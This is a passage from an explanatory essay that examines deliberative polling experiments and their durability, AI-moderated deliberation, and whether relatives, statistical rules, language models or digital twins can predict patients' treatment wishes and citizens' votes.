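3. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups. Moderators keep their own opinions to themselves, and each group agrees on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another.
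4. The participants answer the original survey again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussion.

The participants do not vote or try to reach a consensus, so each of them can leave with a different opinion.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three completed the final survey, and a control group of 844 people answered almost the same questions at home. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report some very large changes:

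| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
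| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |
| Give every newborn child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group's views hardly changed. Democrats who stopped supporting expensive proposals said they were worried about the national debt, and some participants doubted that one minimum wage would suit every part of the country.

The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning roughly that many members of the two parties stood at opposite ends of the scale and most of their fellow members leaned the same way. On 20 of these, the parties moved significantly closer together than in the control group, or ended up on the same side. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals.

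People who had started at 0 or 10 on the scale moved towards the other side, on average, on all 26 polarised proposals. The participants also moved significantly more than the control group did. Without that comparison, the movement would be weak evidence, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, so even careless answers would bring the average back towards the middle in either group.

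Deliberation barely changed opinions on a proposal to repeal the estate tax, with neither party's average position moving by more than a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale. The survey question already mentioned that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million, and a similar fact had a large effect in Kuziemko's experiment. Perhaps the participants had little left to learn that mattered to them.

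The people who agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas may also have been unusually open to persuasion. The researchers later compared the two groups' answers from before the event and found no significant difference on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. They also found almost no difference in whether people thought that those who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. These results make the worry less serious, although willingness to travel and talk to strangers is hard to measure fully.

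### Learning or going along with the group

A participant who changes her mind may have learned something or may have gone along with the people around her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes, because members hear mostly one side and want to fit in. The mixed groups and the private survey should reduce both the one-sidedness and the pressure to fit in. More than 90% of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

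One way to investigate is to give some people the information without the discussion. Researchers did this in Tanzania, where they asked people how the country should use its natural gas. According to IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*, they polled 2,000 people and then brought 400 of them together for two days of videos, discussions and questions to experts. Deliberation increased support for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home, and for limits on government borrowing. But information alone had no significant effect, as Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) report in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*

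This result makes the objection harder to dismiss. If people's views change little when they hear the facts but a lot when they discuss them, the discussion may be changing their views for reasons other than the facts. Fishkin replies that people take facts seriously when they expect to explain their views to others. Someone who would skim a leaflet at home may read it carefully if he has to discuss it with a dozen strangers the next morning.

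Random assignment to small groups also lets researchers test whether participants influence one another. If they do, someone in a group that by chance starts out more conservative should end up more conservative than someone in a liberal group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence that other group members or the facilitator had affected the Tanzanian results, but with only 400 participants, moderate influence would be hard to detect. Even if the study had found an effect, that would not have proved conformity, because people in different groups also hear different arguments.

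In Dallas, people's feelings changed along with their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average warmth towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented immigrants. A Republican who heard such a story may have learned how the law affects families, which would make his new preference belief-driven. He may also have come to care more about those families, which is a change in taste. Both changes could be part of honest reflection, but Harsanyi's definition of true preferences holds tastes fixed, so it could count only the first.

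### Who chooses the facts

Nobody can read everything about immigration in a weekend, so someone has to decide what goes into the briefing, and critics can fairly say that this choice helps determine the result. Even giving each side equal space can influence the result, since it may make a weak case look as good as a strong one.

The organisers reply that people who disagree with one another checked the materials, and that participants could raise other arguments, question the experts and send queries to neutral fact-checkers. The results also make a simple partisan bias less likely because, although participants moved to the left in four of the five areas, one of the largest shifts was to the right, on the economy.

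This answers the charge of favouring one party better than it answers the general objection. A committee of Republicans and Democrats may leave out considerations that neither party cares about. The sample contained only registered voters, so participants could hear about undocumented immigrants from people who knew them, but never from the immigrants themselves. An experimenter could measure the problem by having two independent committees write briefings on the same proposals and randomly assigning each participant to read one of them. If both groups reached the same conclusions, the choice of facts would matter less than critics fear.

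### What fades

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups. It combines each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, the participants' scores had moved much of the way back, and there was no clear lasting effect compared with the control group. According to PolicyEd, an educational website of the Hoover Institution, participants' feelings about the other party had also mostly reverted within a year.

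Views that change do not always return fully to where they started. In a later America in One Room poll on democratic reform, Republican support for letting people register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend and was still 38% three months later.

Fishkin and his co-authors reply that fading matters little if the purpose is to advise a government. The participants reached their conclusions while the arguments were fresh, so those conclusions count as a recommendation. This is reasonable for public consultation, just as a jury's verdict stands even if the jurors later forget the evidence.

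It is less clear which answer is closer to what a participant truly wants. If she forgot the reasons that had persuaded her, her answer on the Sunday in Dallas was probably better considered. If she learned something new during the pandemic, the later answer may be better. She may also have been influenced at home by friends who all think alike, or have gone along with the group in Dallas and returned to her own opinion afterwards. Researchers could learn more by reminding some participants of the arguments before asking again. If their views went back to what they were at the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the most likely explanation.

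Votes showed a different pattern. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The two groups still had similar demographics and party loyalties, so dropouts do not explain the gap. The researchers did not ask about the policies again that autumn.

The researchers think the weekend made people more engaged in politics. Participants were more likely to follow the campaign and to believe that their opinions were worth listening to. The difference in voting was greatest among people who had been slightly left of centre on policy before the weekend, so deliberation may have brought their votes into line with policy views they already held. If so, the weekend had a lasting effect on how they pursued what they wanted, but little lasting effect on which policies they wanted. The statistical support for this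 explanation holds only if nothing unmeasured made the same people both more engaged and more likely to vote for Biden.

### Using AI to run the discussion

A weekend in a hotel is expensive, and few members of the public will ever attend one. Researchers at Stanford have therefore built an online platform with an automated moderator. According to Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate*, the platform puts people into video calls of ten, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts quiet participants to speak and intervenes if anyone becomes rude. The column reports that a poll on proposals before the Finnish parliament produced similar results with the platform and with human moderators, although its writer had a fellowship with an organisation promoting the method. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether such a moderator can match the effects of meeting face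 to face.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues used AI to mediate group discussions in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

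Unlike an automated moderator, which only has to keep the conversation fair, this system proposes what people should agree on. Its success is better evidence that people can find a statement they are willing to endorse than that they have learned what they want, because a statement can win support by being vague. People divided over immigration might all accept that the rules should be "fair and workable" and still disagree about how many people to admit. Asking each person privately about specific proposals before and after, as in a deliberative poll, would show whether they had also moved closer to agreement on those.

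### Comparison with the statistical estimates

If the statistical models are right about what informed people would want, their predictions should roughly match what happens when people become informed. Althaus's model predicted that an informed American public would be further to the left on the environment and further to the right on the limits of government. In Dallas, participants also moved to the left on the environment, and many Democrats turned against costly government programmes. These shifts were in the directions the model predicted, although the questions were different and Althaus's surveys were about three decades older.

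The sizes of the shifts do not agree so well. Althaus's average shift was 6.5 points. In Dallas, support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose by 22 points among Democrats and 39 among Republicans, so the two parties combined must have moved by at least 22. This was one of the most dramatic results, so an average over all 47 proposals would be a fairer comparison. But we might also expect a larger shift in Dallas if arguments about a particular proposal change people's minds more than the general knowledge that Althaus measured does.

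On taxes, the two methods may even give opposite results. In the survey that Lupia and his colleagues analysed, better-informed Republicans were more supportive of the 2001 tax cut, so a model based on them would predict that other Republicans would support it more if they were informed. But after deliberating, Republicans' average support for lowering the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% fell from 5.8 to 3.5 on the 10-point scale. These were different taxes at different times, and deliberating with Democrats may have influenced the Republicans. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that people who become informed will come to think like members of their party who already were.

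The follow-up survey, ten months after the weekend, gives another reason for caution. Participants were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress, the kind of question researchers often use to decide who counts as informed. But their views on policy were no longer clearly different from the control group's. The gain in knowledge may have been too small to have a noticeable effect on their views, or knowing such facts may do little by itself to change what people want.

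## Predicting one person's wishes from records

Experimenters can give people information and ask them again, but a doctor cannot do this with a patient in a coma. Someone else, usually a relative, has to decide how to treat her. In many countries the relative is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made if she were able to, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that this standard combines a factual question about what she would have decided with a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer.

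### How well relatives guess

Researchers usually use imaginary cases to test how well relatives can predict a patient's wishes. They ask a competent person whether she would want, say, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and separately ask a relative to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. The relatives predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Those the patient had chosen to speak for her did no better than those the law would have appointed.

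The evidence is mixed on whether discussing these decisions beforehand helps relatives predict a patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues report no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reaches a similar view. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review that found a median accuracy of 71%, includes a study of 50 pairs in which relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. Perhaps many conversations are too vague to help. A daughter who has heard her mother say that she never wants to be a burden still has to guess whether her mother would want antibiotics.

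Whether 68% is a good score depends on how easy the questions were. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 emergency patients in Michigan to imagine having a stroke, and asked the people who had come with them, mostly partners and relatives, to predict their choices. We can compare these predictions with a simple alternative, which is to give every patient the answer that most patients gave:

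| Choice | Companions' accuracy | Commonest answer | Accuracy of always guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | The drug | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | The drug | 90.5% |
| The drug or a trial of an experimental treatment | 74% | The drug | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial that adjusts as results come in | 49% | The trial | 58% |

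The simple guess is more accurate in every case. The comparison is a little unfair, because it uses the patients' own answers to find the most common one, and in the last case another sample might have had a different majority. But in the first three cases, someone with a good survey of earlier patients could have done nearly as well without meeting any of these patients.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a method predicts the wishes of unusual patients. Of the 43 patients who would have joined the first trial, companions identified only nine. Always guessing the most common answer, that a patient would not join, would have identified none. The companions were less accurate overall because they also wrongly predicted that 18 of the other 157 patients would join. A patient with unusual wishes might therefore prefer her husband's guess to the more accurate rule, since the rule is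 certain to be wrong about her.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on what most Americans say they want. The rule uses no information about a patient except her medical condition. It predicts that she wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will end up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. In the cases where the researchers could compare the rule with relatives' predictions, the rule was right 78.5% of the time. Relatives, who had often known the patient for decades, were right 78.4% of the time. Many of the cases described the patient's prospects only in words, so the researchers had to decide whether to class each description as hopeful.

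### Adding information about the patient

If a rule about the average person predicts patients' wishes as well as relatives do, a rule that accounts for how people differ might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use surveys to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would want.

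Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built a first version of a patient preference predictor using a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have, and a third added more about the person's individual preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, and the best averaged 70.6% accuracy.

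Other analyses of the same Swiss survey give a rough idea of how much the models added. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that 65.2% of people aged 58 and over wanted resuscitation. Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, put the figure at 58.6%. The samples were not identical, but if Starke's was similar, predicting that everyone wants resuscitation would have been right about 59 to 65% of the time. The best model, at 70.6%, would then have predicted correctly for about 5 to 12 more patients in every hundred. This would be a useful improvement, but much smaller than the model's gain of about 21 in every hundred over a coin toss.

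Language models may be able to predict a patient's treatment choices from that patient's earlier choices. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted about 70% of choices between treatments after seeing a sample of the same patient's choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* seems to describe an earlier stage of the project, which used 50 artificial patients based on real people's choices about cancer care. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.

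A coin toss, which would be right half the time, is a weak baseline for judging these predictions. If one treatment offers much longer survival for slightly more money, nearly everyone will choose it, so a model can predict the choice without learning anything about the individual. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy of around 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. They say it is unclear whether language models can predict the choices of people whose preferences differ.

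*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this more directly by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Giving language models 20 of a person's answers produced little or no consistent improvement in their predictions of that person's other answers. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 answers predicted 82% of the person's other choices, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. So the answers contained enough information to predict much of what the person would choose, but the language models did not make use of it. The study only tested models that read the examples in a prompt, and retraining a model on a person's answers might work better.

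### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model, usually a language model given a person's data, built to answer questions as that person would. Unlike the models of kidney choices, it is meant to answer many kinds of questions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and compared its answers to survey questions with the person's own.

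People do not always agree with themselves, so the researchers also asked them the same questions again two weeks later. They then divided the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency:

*normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats*.

If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68%, the twin's normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85. The twins averaged 0.83, while models that had only demographic facts about each person scored 0.74. If people repeated about 80% of their answers, the twins would have matched roughly 66% and the demographic models 59%, so two hours of conversation would have added about seven answers in every hundred.

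Normalising is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to predict slips, but 1 is not the maximum score. A person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time repeats only 68% of her answers, so a twin that always gave her usual answer would score 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18. The calculation also treats every changed answer as inconsistency, although some people may have thought about a question during the two weeks and changed their minds.

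Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They used detailed survey data to build digital twins of real people, then compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies. For each of 164 outcomes, they measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. At that level, differences between the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

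The two results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Suppose 90 out of 100 people support a policy, and 90 of their twins do too, but the ten twins that oppose it all belong to supporters. The twins match 80% of the answers but identify none of the opponents. The two studies also used different questions, and Peng and his co-authors tested many responses to situations that the twins' data did not describe.

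Detailed personal data made the twins better at predicting how people differed from one another, but not much better at predicting a specific person's exact answer. The twins also varied less than real people, and performed better for educated, richer and politically moderate participants. A patient with rare religious convictions would therefore have particular reason to distrust a twin, even if twins did well on average.

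### The argument over a patient's twin

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on a patient's emails, medical records and other writings to predict what treatment the patient would want. In a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They argue that the idea is promising enough to develop, particularly for patients who have no relatives to speak for them.

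The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that writing like a patient is a different task from predicting her choices. He also points out that changing the politeness or wording of a request can change a language model's answer, so it is hard to say which answer is its prediction. Earp and colleagues accept that this needs careful testing, but note that the way a choice is described affects people's judgement too. One solution is to combine the answers to many versions of the question, which would make the prediction steadier, though it could still be wrong.

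Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the problem goes beyond wording. ("P4" is short for personalised patient preference predictor.) Her argument runs as follows:

1. Either the patient's records contain evidence of her own values that bears on the decision, or they do not.
2. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to look at that evidence directly, so they do not need the twin.
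3. If they do not, the twin can only fall back on patterns it learned from other people, so it does not tell them what she in particular valued.

She imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The model might correctly predict that a patient who does both would refuse, but the prediction wouldn't be based on the patient's beliefs about life support. It may also mislead the patient's family, because it would sound like the patient whether or not it was based on anything the patient had said.

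Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them to the family word for word, with their dates and context. If the patient once wrote that she would rather die than live on a machine, her family could then see whether she was discussing a dying friend or complaining about her office computer. Training a language model on the message would probably lose that distinction.

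Her argument is less convincing when the evidence consists of many small clues. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, none of a person's 20 answers stated what they would choose next, and reading the answers one by one might not have revealed it. But a simple model could combine them into a fairly good prediction specific to that person. Those answers all concerned the same kind of choice, though, and it is much harder to infer from a thousand emails about holidays and work whether someone would want a ventilator.

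Even after the right statements are found, relatives still have to make the final prediction, which they often get wrong. An experiment could randomly assign relatives to predict alone, with the patient's own statements, or with a twin's prediction, and see which group came closest to the patient's answers.

Both sides also cite Park's results, which Earp and colleagues report as an accuracy of about 85% and Marchegiani as correct inferences 84% of the time. These figures overstate the twins' accuracy, because the score had been divided by how consistently people gave their own answers. Marchegiani is right that the experiment is only indirect evidence for the proposed predictor, since Park's models were given an interview in a prompt rather than retrained on years of messages.

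Some critics hold that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient unless it rested on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they do not know why. They add that a predictor could offer reasons for people to assess, such as a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke.

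An email like this would be good evidence if it was real and the family could read it. But it would not show why the model made its prediction. Like the people in the choice blindness experiments, a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer. In this case, Marchegiani's search would also find the most useful part of the explanation.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, raise a separate question about authority. An advance directive is a document in which a patient says how she wants doctors to treat her if she cannot decide. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a directive is more than evidence of what she wants. She makes a decision by signing it, whereas a prediction, however accurate, is not a decision she has made. Wishes about the end of life can change, so a directive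 may be out of date, but she was entitled to make it.

This suggests following a clear directive first and using predictions only when there is none. Earp and colleagues largely agree, and would normally have relatives and doctors consider the prediction alongside other evidence. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, a post on Bioethics Today, raises the concern that relatives might still feel bound to follow an accurate predictor, even when they think another treatment would be better for the patient.

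A patient could give a predictor more authority by choosing it in advance. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if an accident left them unable to decide. These results don't amount to consent from any particular patient, and some supporters may still have wanted their family to make the final decision. Earp and colleagues also discuss letting a predictor draft a directive while the person can still correct its guesses, adopt them as her own decisions, or reject them.

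### Predicting votes

A model could answer for voters too, not just patients. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo collected people's preferences about policies taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on some of the answers and tested them on others. The models predicted people's preferences more accurately than one would by assuming that each person always preferred the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics.

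This shows that the models could do better than party loyalty alone, but not that they understood each voter, because some proposals may have been popular with both sides. Comparing the models with the most common answer to each question would be a harder test. The researchers also found that adding predicted answers to those of a random sample estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. This could help pollsters even if many individual predictions were wrong.

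Some people would go further and let software vote for citizens. Nobody has time to study every bill before a parliament, so a personal model could cast many more votes than its owner. It would try to vote as its owner would now, whereas modelled democracy would estimate how people would vote if they were informed. Supporters of personal models can point out that elected representatives already vote on people's behalf and often disagree with the people they represent.

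But individual accuracy does not guarantee the right collective result. Suppose 60% of a country supports a bill and the models predict 70% of votes correctly. If they make mistakes equally often about supporters and opponents, they will record support of

*0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%*,

and the bill passes. If all the mistakes concern supporters, recorded support falls to 30% and the bill fails. Errors like these are a real possibility, since Peng and his co-authors found that their twins worked better for some social groups than for others.

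Voting is a way of making a decision, so the point about advance directives applies here too. If someone changed her mind after the model last received her data, it would vote according to her old opinion. Letting her check and change each vote before it counted would restore her control, but would also use up much of the time the system was meant to save. She might also approve the model's choices without reading them carefully.

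### Answers that information would change

All these accuracy tests compare a prediction with what a person says now. As Earp and colleagues explain, the usual way to test a patient predictor is to ask competent people about imaginary cases and see whether its predictions match their answers. A high score would therefore be evidence about stated preferences, but it would not show what the same people would want if they learned more.

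In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who are resuscitated outside a hospital survive to leave one. When Meier and colleagues asked people to choose among four ranges for this figure, only 9.3% chose the correct one, 0 to 25%. Those who did were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for differences such as age, education and health. Knowing the odds may have changed their minds, but people who already planned to refuse may instead have read more about resuscitation. If false hope explains part of the difference, a predictor trained on such a survey will reproduce the effects of that hope and be scored as accurate for doing so.

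An older experiment provides stronger evidence that the odds matter. Donald Murphy and colleagues (1994) asked older patients in the United States whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped during an acute illness, and 41% said yes. After the patients learned their chance of surviving to leave hospital, only 22% said yes, so at least 19% of them changed their answers.

A twin that perfectly reproduced each patient's first answers would have scored 100% on the usual test, but it could have matched at most 81% of the answers patients gave once they knew the odds. Predicting that every patient would refuse would have matched 78% of those later answers.
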